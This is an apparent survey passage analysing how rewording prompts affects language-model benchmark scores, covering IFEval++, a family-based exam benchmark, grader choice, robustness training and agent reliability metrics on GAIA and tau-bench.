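To test this checker, the researchers had a model plant errors in prompts. The checker caught 898 of 900 errors while the researchers were still refining its instructions, and then 2,997 of 3,000 new ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, so the checker could miss more in practice.

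The checker also had no access to the original prompt, so it could test whether a rewording matched the scoring program but not whether it still set the same task. This matters little for IFEval++, which doesn't score the task, but anyone using the method for a benchmark that scores content would have to compare each rewording with its original.

Dong and colleagues also found faults in IFEval's own prompts and list about 50 that they revised. In most of these, the program required English text in capital or lowercase letters, but the prompt did not mention English. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but the program accepted only responses with fewer than six. Another required the model to repeat a request that contained commas and also to avoid commas.

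The researchers argue that most test cases must be valid because GPT-5 passed all ten versions of 78.4% of requests. None of the versions of those requests is impossible, but some versions of the other 21.6% might be. GPT-5 passed all ten versions for 9 of the 17 requests that required JSON, while Qwen3-32B, which did worse on most other types of request, did so for 10. Some of the added formatting rules may be incompatible with JSON, although 17 requests are too few to be sure.

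### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models. The table gives results for five of them, in percent. The three columns after the original score show how often a model passed the original and all three versions of one kind. The last column is the original score raised to the tenth power. Reliable@10 would equal this value if the model had the same chance of success on every version of every request and its failures were independent.

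| Model | Original | With 3 rewordings | With 3 extra requirements | With 3 changed versions | All ten (reliable@10) | Ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 18.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 | 0.8 |
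| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 | 0.4 |

Relative to the original score, GPT-5 fell the least, by 18.3%, and Qwen3-0.6B fell the most, by 61.8%. Rewording accounts for a limited part of these drops. GPT-5 lost 5.5 percentage points when it had to succeed on three rewordings as well as the original, and 17.5 points when it had to succeed on all nine new versions as well. Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.2 and 21.1 points under the same two conditions.

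The ranking of models also changed, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on reliable@10. The jump looks smaller in the scores, since the open models in sixth and eighth place on reliable@10 are only half a point apart, or about three requests. Still, Gemma-3-27B did as well on all ten versions as a model that beat it by four points on the originals, so the original score alone doesn't determine how a model will do on the variants.

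The size of the drop depends on the type of requirement. On average over six strong models, success on requests that required a title fell from 99.1% on single prompts to 96.0% when all ten versions had to succeed. For requests that required capital letters throughout, it fell from 79.7% to 38.7%. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may not learn well which tokens contain lowercase letters.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

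If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version of a request, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time (0.959^10). If it failed every version of the same 4.1% of requests and passed all the others, its reliable@10 would be 95.9%. The observed 78.4% lies in between, so GPT-5's failures are partly concentrated on certain requests.

The clustering is probably stronger than this comparison suggests. The 95.9% applies only to the original prompts, and GPT-5 is likely to do worse on the new versions because some of them are harder. With a lower success rate per version, independent failures would give a score below 66%. The requests for capital letters allow a better comparison, because the published success rate on single prompts appears to cover all ten versions. GPT-5's rate was 80.4%, so if its failures were independent, it would pass all ten versions of 11% of these requests,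 but it passed all ten versions of 44%.

The same arithmetic makes the relative drops a misleading way to compare models. Qwen3-0.6B fails 42% of the original prompts, and a model with that failure rate will usually fail at least one of ten versions. Independent failures would have cut its score by more than 99%, so its drop of 61.8% doesn't by itself show that it is unusually sensitive to variation.

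Some of the drop would occur even if the prompt never changed. In the main experiment, each model gave one response per version and always chose the most likely next token, so the results don't show whether it would have succeeded on a second try. For four models, Dong and colleagues also sampled ten responses to each original prompt, with the usual randomness in choosing tokens.

| Model | Original, one try (%) | Original, all ten tries (%) | Ten versions, one try each (%) |
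|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

For every model, passing all ten versions of a prompt was harder than passing ten tries at the same prompt. Whether rewording alone is harder than repetition is less clear. Llama-3.3-70B failed at least one of four wordings in 11.1% of cases and at least one of ten identical tries in 14.4%. This comparison is rough because the number of tries and the way of choosing tokens differ.

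Many failures also seem to be due to chance, since models do better with more tries. When Qwen3-4B could answer each version three times and a program picked out a response that passed, it overtook Llama-3.3-70B's single-try score of 71.0%. The gains levelled off at about 12 tries. This method needs a program that can recognise a good response, which most open-ended tasks lack.

Training on thousands of similar variants also raised Qwen2.5-7B's reliable@10 score from 34.8% to above 45%, whereas training on Alpaca slightly lowered it. The training variants came from the same 541 IFEval prompts as the test variants, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. The model may therefore have learned these particular requests without becoming more consistent in general.

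### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

IFEval++ tests each version only once, so it can't separate failures that depend on the version from failures that vary between runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 families of four prompts each, and every model answers every prompt six times without tools. The tasks are meant to be easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture, sorting a list or following a formatting rule. Images appear in 79 of the families.

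Each family has one seed prompt and three variants. The variants keep the seed's skill and logic but may change names, the order of clauses, the image or the answer. In one published family, the seed task is to give the color of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use different pictures and replace the second letter with the third letter of each word, every vowel, or the second consonant of each word. These tasks are similar but not identical, so a model that solves only three of the four may have failed the other for a reason other than its phrasing.

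Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and they applied a similar filter to the variants with seven models. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests. However, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after prompt collection ended, so the filter didn't select for those models' own failures.

Selecting prompts that models fail can also select flawed prompts, because a wrong reference answer makes a correct response look like a failure. Of the 251 families that passed a test with human raters, the researchers removed 115 for problems such as ambiguity, a wrong reference answer or a variant that strayed too far from the seed. Some flawed prompts may remain, since Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the remaining failures and marked 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. That share is small, but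 a single bad prompt can make a model fail a whole family, which lowers its score by 0.7 percentage points.

A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the final answers with the references. Most references are short and objective, which leaves less room for disputes about the grader than in open-ended tasks.

### Pass@k, pass^k and a worked family

Suppose a model answers a prompt n times and gets c answers right. To estimate how it would do in k tries, an evaluator can consider every possible choice of k responses from the n. Pass@k is the share of choices with at least one right answer, and pass^k is the share in which all k are right:

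pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is 0 if b is larger than a. With k = 1, both formulas give c/n, the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k never decreases and pass^k never increases.

For a family of four prompts, Kelly and colleagues combine the separate results:

family pass@k = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pass@kⱼ)

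family pass^k = Πⱼ pass^kⱼ

They use k = 4, so family pass^4 estimates the chance that all 16 responses, four for each prompt, are right. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right.

If a model attempts each of the four prompts in a family six times and succeeds 6, 6, 6 and 5 times, the first three prompts have a pass^4 of 1. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four runs of the last prompt, and C(5, 4) = 5 of them contain only correct runs, so its pass^4 is 5/15, or one third. Family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33.3%, so one mistake in 24 runs removes two thirds of the credit for the family.

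| Right answers out of 6, by prompt | One try (%) | Family pass@4 (%) | Family pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 95.8 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 6, 6, 6, 2 | 83.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 83.3 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75.0 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, the model never solves one of the prompts, but family pass@4 is still 100% because the model gives right answers to the other three. This weakens one of the benchmark's main conclusions. Kelly and colleagues found family pass@4 scores of 99.3% to 100% for the top 12 models and inferred that models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. But solving one prompt can be enough to bring the score to 100%, so the score can't show that the model can solve the other three.

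### The top five models and sixteen right answers

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on one try and averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get 16 right in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97^16), so these models' failures must cluster.

The table compares each model's family pass^4, in percent, with two calculations. One assumes that all 16 tries are independent. The other, which Kelly and colleagues also use, raises the model's average pass^4 on single prompts to the fourth power. This allows failures to repeat on the same prompt but assumes that the four prompts in a family are independent.

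| Model | One try | 16 independent tries | Four independent prompts | Observed family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70.1 | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 64.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59.4 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 59.4 | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 48.7 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Average | 96.9 | 60.4 | 83.3 | 85.8 |

Nearly all of the clustering of failures is on single prompts. This raises the average from 60.4% to 83.3%, and the tendency of prompts in the same family to fail together adds only 2.5 points more. With 136 families, the margins of error are about four to six points, so the order of neighbouring models in the table is uncertain.

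A family fails if any attempt fails, so small differences on single tries become large differences in family scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of its responses, which alone lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. An evaluator testing whether a model understands a task might exclude the blocked responses, but a person who needs an answer every time would count them.

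It is also unclear how reliably people would do on this test, because Kelly and colleagues didn't test them on the variants or on repeated tries. Four people attempted each seed prompt once, without tools, and the researchers kept only seeds that at least three of them solved. On these seeds, a single rater was right 90.8% of the time. That is lower than the top five models' scores on one try, although the models also answered the variants. If a person's errors were independent at that rate, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be about 21%, but human errors may well cluster too.

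### Failures across runs and across variants

On average over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half came from prompts that it got right in only some runs. The split is very different for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results barely change from run to run. Its pass@4 on single prompts is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%. It gets about 11 of the 544 prompts wrong almost every time, which is enough to account for the 10 or so families that it fails. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, has a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%, so its results change a great deal from run to run.

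Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on only one of the four prompts. The seed was the most-failed prompt in about a quarter of failing families, as expected by chance, so the variants were not harder than the seeds overall.

When models solve some versions of a task but not others, different models often fail the same version. If each model had its own sensitivities to phrasing, they would tend to fail different ones. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt received 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failed runs out of 108, while the other three prompts had 11 failed runs between them. The simplest explanation is that this variant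 is harder than the others, perhaps because of a detail in its image, or has a flaw that the reviewers missed.

For these reasons, a low family pass^4 is weak evidence of paraphrase sensitivity. It does show that success on one task doesn't guarantee success on a very similar one, which matters to anyone who tries a model on a few examples before relying on it.

### Mostly visual errors

A model judge attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A second model judge chose the same cause in 84% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Humans only spot-checked the labels.

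The results on text-based tasks are more relevant to instruction following. GPT-6.2 Astra reached a family pass^4 of 98.3% in the category that covers arithmetic, sorting, editing text and obeying formatting rules. That score fell to 57.2% at its low reasoning setting, where it used an average of 14 reasoning tokens per prompt over the whole exam instead of 204. Its score on visual tasks fell less, from 90.2% to 83.7%. At the low setting, it still got 94.9% of all answers right on one try. Anyone reporting a model's reliability therefore needs to state the reasoning setting, because a lower setting may be much less dependable even when the success rate on single tries looks similar.

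The judge identified 132 cases in which a model made a mistake carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model derived the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

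## Twelve prompt templates and two graders: how much paraphrase sensitivity comes from the scoring

When an evaluator rewords a request and the score falls, the model may have failed, or the grader may have missed a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Earlier researchers mostly attributed such drops to the model. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions, covering over 6.5 million instances. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking, as Sadrieh recounts in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

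*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid grading. Its results support the argument for average scores, which hardly depend on the prompt template when a model judge grades the answers. But answers to individual questions still change, and a stable average can hide those changes.

### Measures of spread and rank stability

The best-to-worst gap is a model's accuracy with its best wording minus its accuracy with its worst. The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies across all the wordings. For example, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap tends to widen as evaluators add wordings, even if no wording is really better than another, because it is the difference between the luckiest and unluckiest results.

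Someone choosing between models may care more about whether the wording changes their order. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of K models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Twelve wordings give 66 pairs of rankings, and Hua and colleagues average the correlation over all of them. If two neighbouring models swap places, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.8 with four models but only to 0.96 with seven, so averages based on different numbers of models aren't directly comparable.

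POSIX, a prompt sensitivity index that Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no grader. For N wordings x₁ to x_N of one request, to which the model responds with y₁ to y_N, it is

POSIX = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ and P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives this response to wording xᵢ. The evaluator then averages the result over many requests. The index is 0 if each response is equally likely under every wording. It can be high even when all the responses are right, for instance if one wording leads the model to answer in a word and another in a full sentence.

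### The same questions under two graders

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates per benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts, changing only the text around each question. Three multiple-choice science tests, ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond, share one set of twelve. Those templates differ in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and reply format. One specifies the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another just ends with "Response:". The other benchmarks are NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

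The rigid grader depends on the benchmark. For multiple choice, it selects the option to which the model assigns the highest likelihood. For NarrativeQA, it measures word overlap with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets half credit if the reference is "50 years". For MATH, a program extracts the answer and tests whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference. The alternative grader is a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is given the question, the reference and the model's answer, and judges whether the answer matches the reference.

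The largest reported difference between the graders is for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25, which is what guessing would give, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 around a mean of 0.90. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 for the judged accuracies, but twelve values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.034. The intended figure may be 0.017.)

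On the multiple-choice tests, however, the two graders don't score the same output. Likelihood scoring uses the probability of each option as the next token, while the judge scores the model's written answer. If a template asks for a full sentence, the probability of a bare "A" as the next token may be a poor guide to which option the model would choose. The result for Gemma-2 is therefore strong evidence against likelihood scoring with varied templates, but it doesn't show that a program scoring the written answers would have missed correct ones. NarrativeQA is a better test of that because both graders score written answers there.

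The table shows the average rank correlation between templates. The first two columns of figures use the same models: the four open models for multiple choice, one open and three proprietary models for NarrativeQA, and all seven for MATH.

| Benchmark | Rigid grader | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
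| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | not available | not available | 0.81 |

The judge made rankings more stable on every benchmark except MATH. On GPQA Diamond, though, the ranking of the four open models still changed a lot from template to template. These small models may score so close together on a hard test that a few answers can change their order. Adding three proprietary models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because they outscore the open ones whatever the template.

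On MATH, the rigid grader was as stable as the judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that a well-designed program can grade varied answers reliably, which is consistent with this grader's use of equivalence tests. But the MATH templates vary less than the others. They mostly swap short labels such as "Problem:" and "Task:", and some have identical text and differ only in the worked examples before the question. The result therefore gives little evidence of how the program would handle larger changes to the prompt.

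The choice of judge can also affect the spread. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Most other models' standard deviations stayed nearly the same with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

To check the judge, three students graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, producing 10,800 labels for 3,600 answers. Each benchmark's answers came from a single model, Gemma-2 for multiple choice and GPT-4.1-mini for the rest. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the students' majority verdict was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed least with each other.

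### Stable averages and changing answers

According to the students' labels, all twelve templates produced a right answer or all twelve produced a wrong one on 73% of the questions. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed between templates, but on 7 of the 50 questions at least one template gave a different result from the others.

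An example with ten questions and three wordings shows how this can happen.

| | Right with wording 1 | Right with wording 2 | Right with wording 3 | Best-to-worst gap | Questions whose result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1–7 | 1–5, 8, 9 | 1–6, 10 | 0 points | 5 of 10 |
| Model B | 1–7 | 1–7 | 1–5 | 20 points | 2 of 10 |

Model A gets seven questions right with each wording, so its gap and standard deviation are both 0. But they are not always the same seven, and the wording decides the result on half of the questions. Model B has a much larger gap, but its results change on only two questions. Someone comparing models by their averages can ignore the changes in Model A, but they matter to a user who asks one question once. A rule that gives credit for a question only if the model gets it right with every wording, such as reliable@k or family pass^k, would give Model A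 50%.

The 27% of questions with a changing result may exaggerate what such a user would notice, because a question counts even if only one of its twelve results differs. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, here the templates. Kappa is 0.81 over all the benchmarks. With only two possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least one half, so two templates picked at random lead to different verdicts on at most (1 − 0.81) × 0.5, or about 9.5%, of the questions on average. For GPQA Diamond, where kappa is 0.67, the limit is about 16.5%.

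On the other hand, some of the agreement reflects consistent failure, because a question that a model gets wrong with every template counts as stable. Sadrieh therefore also reports how much the score on a single example varies when only the examples that the model solves with at least one template are included.

Sadrieh compares the two kinds of stability directly with what he calls the interaction fraction:

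interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template's average scores) / (average gap between the best and worst score on a single example)

The fraction is 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B. Across four models and eleven datasets, it averaged 54%, so the gap between average scores reflected less than half of the variation on single examples. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text, it was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly all examples. A high fraction doesn't prove that particular templates suit particular examples, because the best template would also differ from one example to the next if results varied at random.

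Researchers can also measure the effect of wording without a grader. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) used twelve templates and measured the log-probability of the correct next token in models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, equivalent prompts started with nearly identical internal representations, which grew more different from layer to layer. Making the representations identical at a chosen layer reduced the difference in log-probability. Rigid grading can't explain that result, but a change in probability doesn't always change the answer, and the models are small.

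### Training models to handle different wordings

If grading caused nearly all paraphrase sensitivity, there would be little reason to train against it. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with other kinds of tasks, using human-written templates throughout. After training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the average score. Based on their published scores, the gap was about 56% for ordinary training, with one template per dataset, and 40% to 47% for the methods that use several templates.

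Some of these methods only change how the training examples are mixed. Using one template per training batch, but all of them over the course of training, raised Llama-3.2-1B's score with the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. Two others add a training objective. PPCL penalises the model for giving different output probabilities under different wordings, and CoIN pulls together the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts. CoIN strongly changed the representations it targets, and PPCL made outputs more consistent on the training tasks in two of the four models, but neither reliably beat simple mixing on new tasks.

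This study graded answers with ROUGE-L, which compares words, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies. A model that answers "True" where the reference is "Yes" gets no credit. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not use a model judge, but they rescored the answers by likelihood. For models trained on one template per dataset, this cut the gap from 0.337 to 0.073 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.211 to 0.194 for Llama-3.1-8B. Likelihood scoring reduced measured sensitivity here, although it had greatly increased it for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge.

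The smaller gap may not be the more accurate one. Under likelihood scoring, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 0.497, and guessing on these eleven datasets would give about 0.42, so a bad template had little room to lower the score. It is still unclear how much of the 40% to 57% comes from the grader, though the models had learned the expected answer format in training, which should make missed right answers less common.

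Sadrieh's thesis uses the same grader and nearly the same data but tries to reduce variation on single examples. Ordinary training averages the parameter changes that different templates call for. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the size of the changes. Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES works in three steps:

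1. For each template, it discards the smallest 20% of the changes.
2. For each parameter, it picks the direction with the larger total change across templates.
3. It averages only the changes in that direction.

On the two smallest models, this method roughly halved the variance of an example's score across templates. The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. Even on the small models, the method did not give the best results with the worst template.

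The grading dispute probably affects this result less. Sadrieh read the outputs for six examples from COPA, a test of cause and effect, and every output was one of the two answer choices, so the variation came from the model's choices rather than from phrasing the grader failed to recognise. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under all templates in four of the six examples, but in one of those four the answer was wrong. Six examples are too few to rule out grading errors elsewhere, and Sadrieh chose them because their results varied so much.

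*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* covers ordinary training on a single instruction. The model ranks passages by how much more likely the label "Relevant" is than "Irrelevant", and the score measures the quality of the top ten on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the standard deviation of the score across ten instructions was 0.0905 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.0332 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0126 for Qwen3-8B. Training cut it by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the largest, it fell with one training instruction and rose with another, but neither change was statistically significant.

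These scores also depend on likelihoods, but the grading dispute casts less doubt on them than on the ARC-Challenge results, because all ten instructions ask for the same two labels. The same study shows that the grader can still matter when the format is fixed. On a product-search task, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time. The standard deviation of its accuracy rose after training from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction, when the grader used the label it wrote. When the grader used the more likely label, the standard deviation fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 with one training instruction and rose to 0.0138 with the other. These differences are tiny, though. The accuracies appear to come from 600 test cases, so a difference of 0.005 in accuracy is three answers.

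*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) measures sensitivity with POSIX, which needs no grader. Instruction tuning normally trains a model to predict the response but not the prompt. The paper tests other weightings of the two on 15 combinations of model and training data. The normal weighting gave the lowest sensitivity in only one combination, and putting less weight on the response consistently reduced sensitivity. These results show that training affects how much the wording changes a model's probabilities, but they don't show whether the answers stay right.

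### Wording and chance

A single run per wording, as in the main IFEval++ test, mixes the effect of wording with chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of right and wrong answers into three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of a question + variance between runs of the same wording

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time with one wording and 50% of the time with another. The variance between the wordings is 0.04. The variance between runs is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first wording and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, or 0.17 on average. Wording therefore accounts for 0.04 out of 0.21, or 19%, of the variance. *Brittlebench* has one run per wording, so its estimate of the effect of wording is an upper bound.

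Two studies suggest that results can vary considerably between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in creative tasks to differences between a model's responses to the same prompt. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which tests reasoning, repeating a run explained only about 1% of the variance, but about a quarter remained unexplained. The 1% appears to cover only differences in how well whole runs did. If so, the unexplained quarter would include changes in single answers from run to run, and a stable average would again hide them.

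Using a model judge doesn't solve this problem. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions, had a model write ten variants of each, and had another model grade the responses from 1 to 100. Scores varied less across the variants of instructions with higher average scores, and the researchers concluded that good performance and robustness to wording go together. But each prompt got only one response, so the variation includes chance differences between responses and between the judge's ratings. Scores near the maximum also have less room to vary. Some variants added irrelevant context, ambiguity or typing errors, so not all of them were paraphrases.

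A better design varies one thing at a time. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates the effect of chance from ten random seeds with a single wording, and the effect of wording from 30 wordings with random sampling turned off. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires all wordings to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates don't meet this requirement because they change the answer format along with the wording. Part of the instability they found under likelihood scoring may therefore come from switching between letters and numbers, which by itself completely reversed the ranking of the four open models on ARC-Challenge.

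## GAIA and τ-bench: reworded requests and differing paths in agent tasks

An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, which it can use many times before it finishes a task. The steps in its trace are actions, which can change things outside the text. If an agent cancels the wrong flight, it can't undo the mistake by writing a correction on the next line, as a model can with a wrong number in a solution. The final result may also be something other than text. When a customer asks for a different flight, the result is the booking in the airline's database, and a program can grade the task by comparing the database with the required end state.

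Agent tasks also rarely have a single correct sequence of actions. An agent can look up the booking before or after it searches for flights, so an evaluator can't simply compare each action with a reference, the way SIFo does with written steps.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks. GAIA's questions take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation, and a program checks whether the short final answer matches the reference. The study used only the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's policies and changes bookings. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 have known faults. The protocol calls for five runs of each task and five rewordings of each request.

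### Wording, tool faults and changed formats

The study measures prompt robustness as a ratio of two averages:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy with reworded requests / accuracy with original requests, 1)

An agent that solves 60% of the tasks with the original wording and 48% with the new wordings scores 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8. Two other measures are calculated the same way. One covers runs in which tools sometimes time out or return errors. The other covers runs in which data and tools change format but not content, so "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".

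Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives these scores, shown here for seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reworded requests | Tool faults | Changed formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
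| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Models still differ in how well they handle reworded requests, but most handle tool faults and format changes well. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 12 of the 15 models average at least 0.95 across both benchmarks with tool faults, nine with changed formats, and only two with reworded requests.

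The result for tool faults is less impressive than it looks. The fault program interferes with 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it retries each of these calls up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so an error reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would see no error in 81% of runs.

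The rewordings can also change a task's difficulty. GPT-4o wrote them to imitate casual typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. In one published example, the original request is for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. A rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent can skip the first two steps. The researchers filtered out formatting residue and variants of under ten characters, but these filters wouldn't catch a change like this. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from tasks that became easier or harder.

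Prompt robustness averaged 0.82 on GAIA and about 0.90 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of tool calls make sense, than on GAIA, where it can start the agent on a different web search. Grading could also contribute to the gap. GAIA requires a matching answer, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies if a casual request leads the agent to answer in a different form. The phrasing of the agent's replies can't affect τ-bench's database check.

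However, 26 tasks are too few to measure small effects of wording. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and a prompt robustness of 0.872. These figures are consistent with 47 successes in 78 attempts with the original wording and 41 with new wordings. The accuracy implies three attempts per task instead of the planned five, since no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 60.3%. GPT-5.2's results were mixed on six tasks even when the wording stayed the same. With that much variation, two such totals could differ by three or four successes by chance, so a loss of six is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

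### What the ratio hides

Like the best-to-worst gap, prompt robustness compares averages, so it misses changes on individual tasks that cancel out. On a set of ten tasks, an agent that solves tasks 1 to 6 with the original wording and tasks 5 to 10 with a new one scores a perfect 1, although the result changed on eight tasks.

The ratio also makes the same loss look larger for a weaker model. On GAIA, rewording lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy by over nine percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's by a little over four, yet their robustness scores are 0.88 and 0.66. A model with so few successes can also get a perfect score. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a prompt robustness of 1.000 next to an accuracy of 20.5%.

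The score is capped at 1, so an agent that does better with new wordings gets the same score as one that does equally well with the new and original wordings. Chance can lower the score but can't raise it above 1, so an agent unaffected by wording would still average slightly less than 1.

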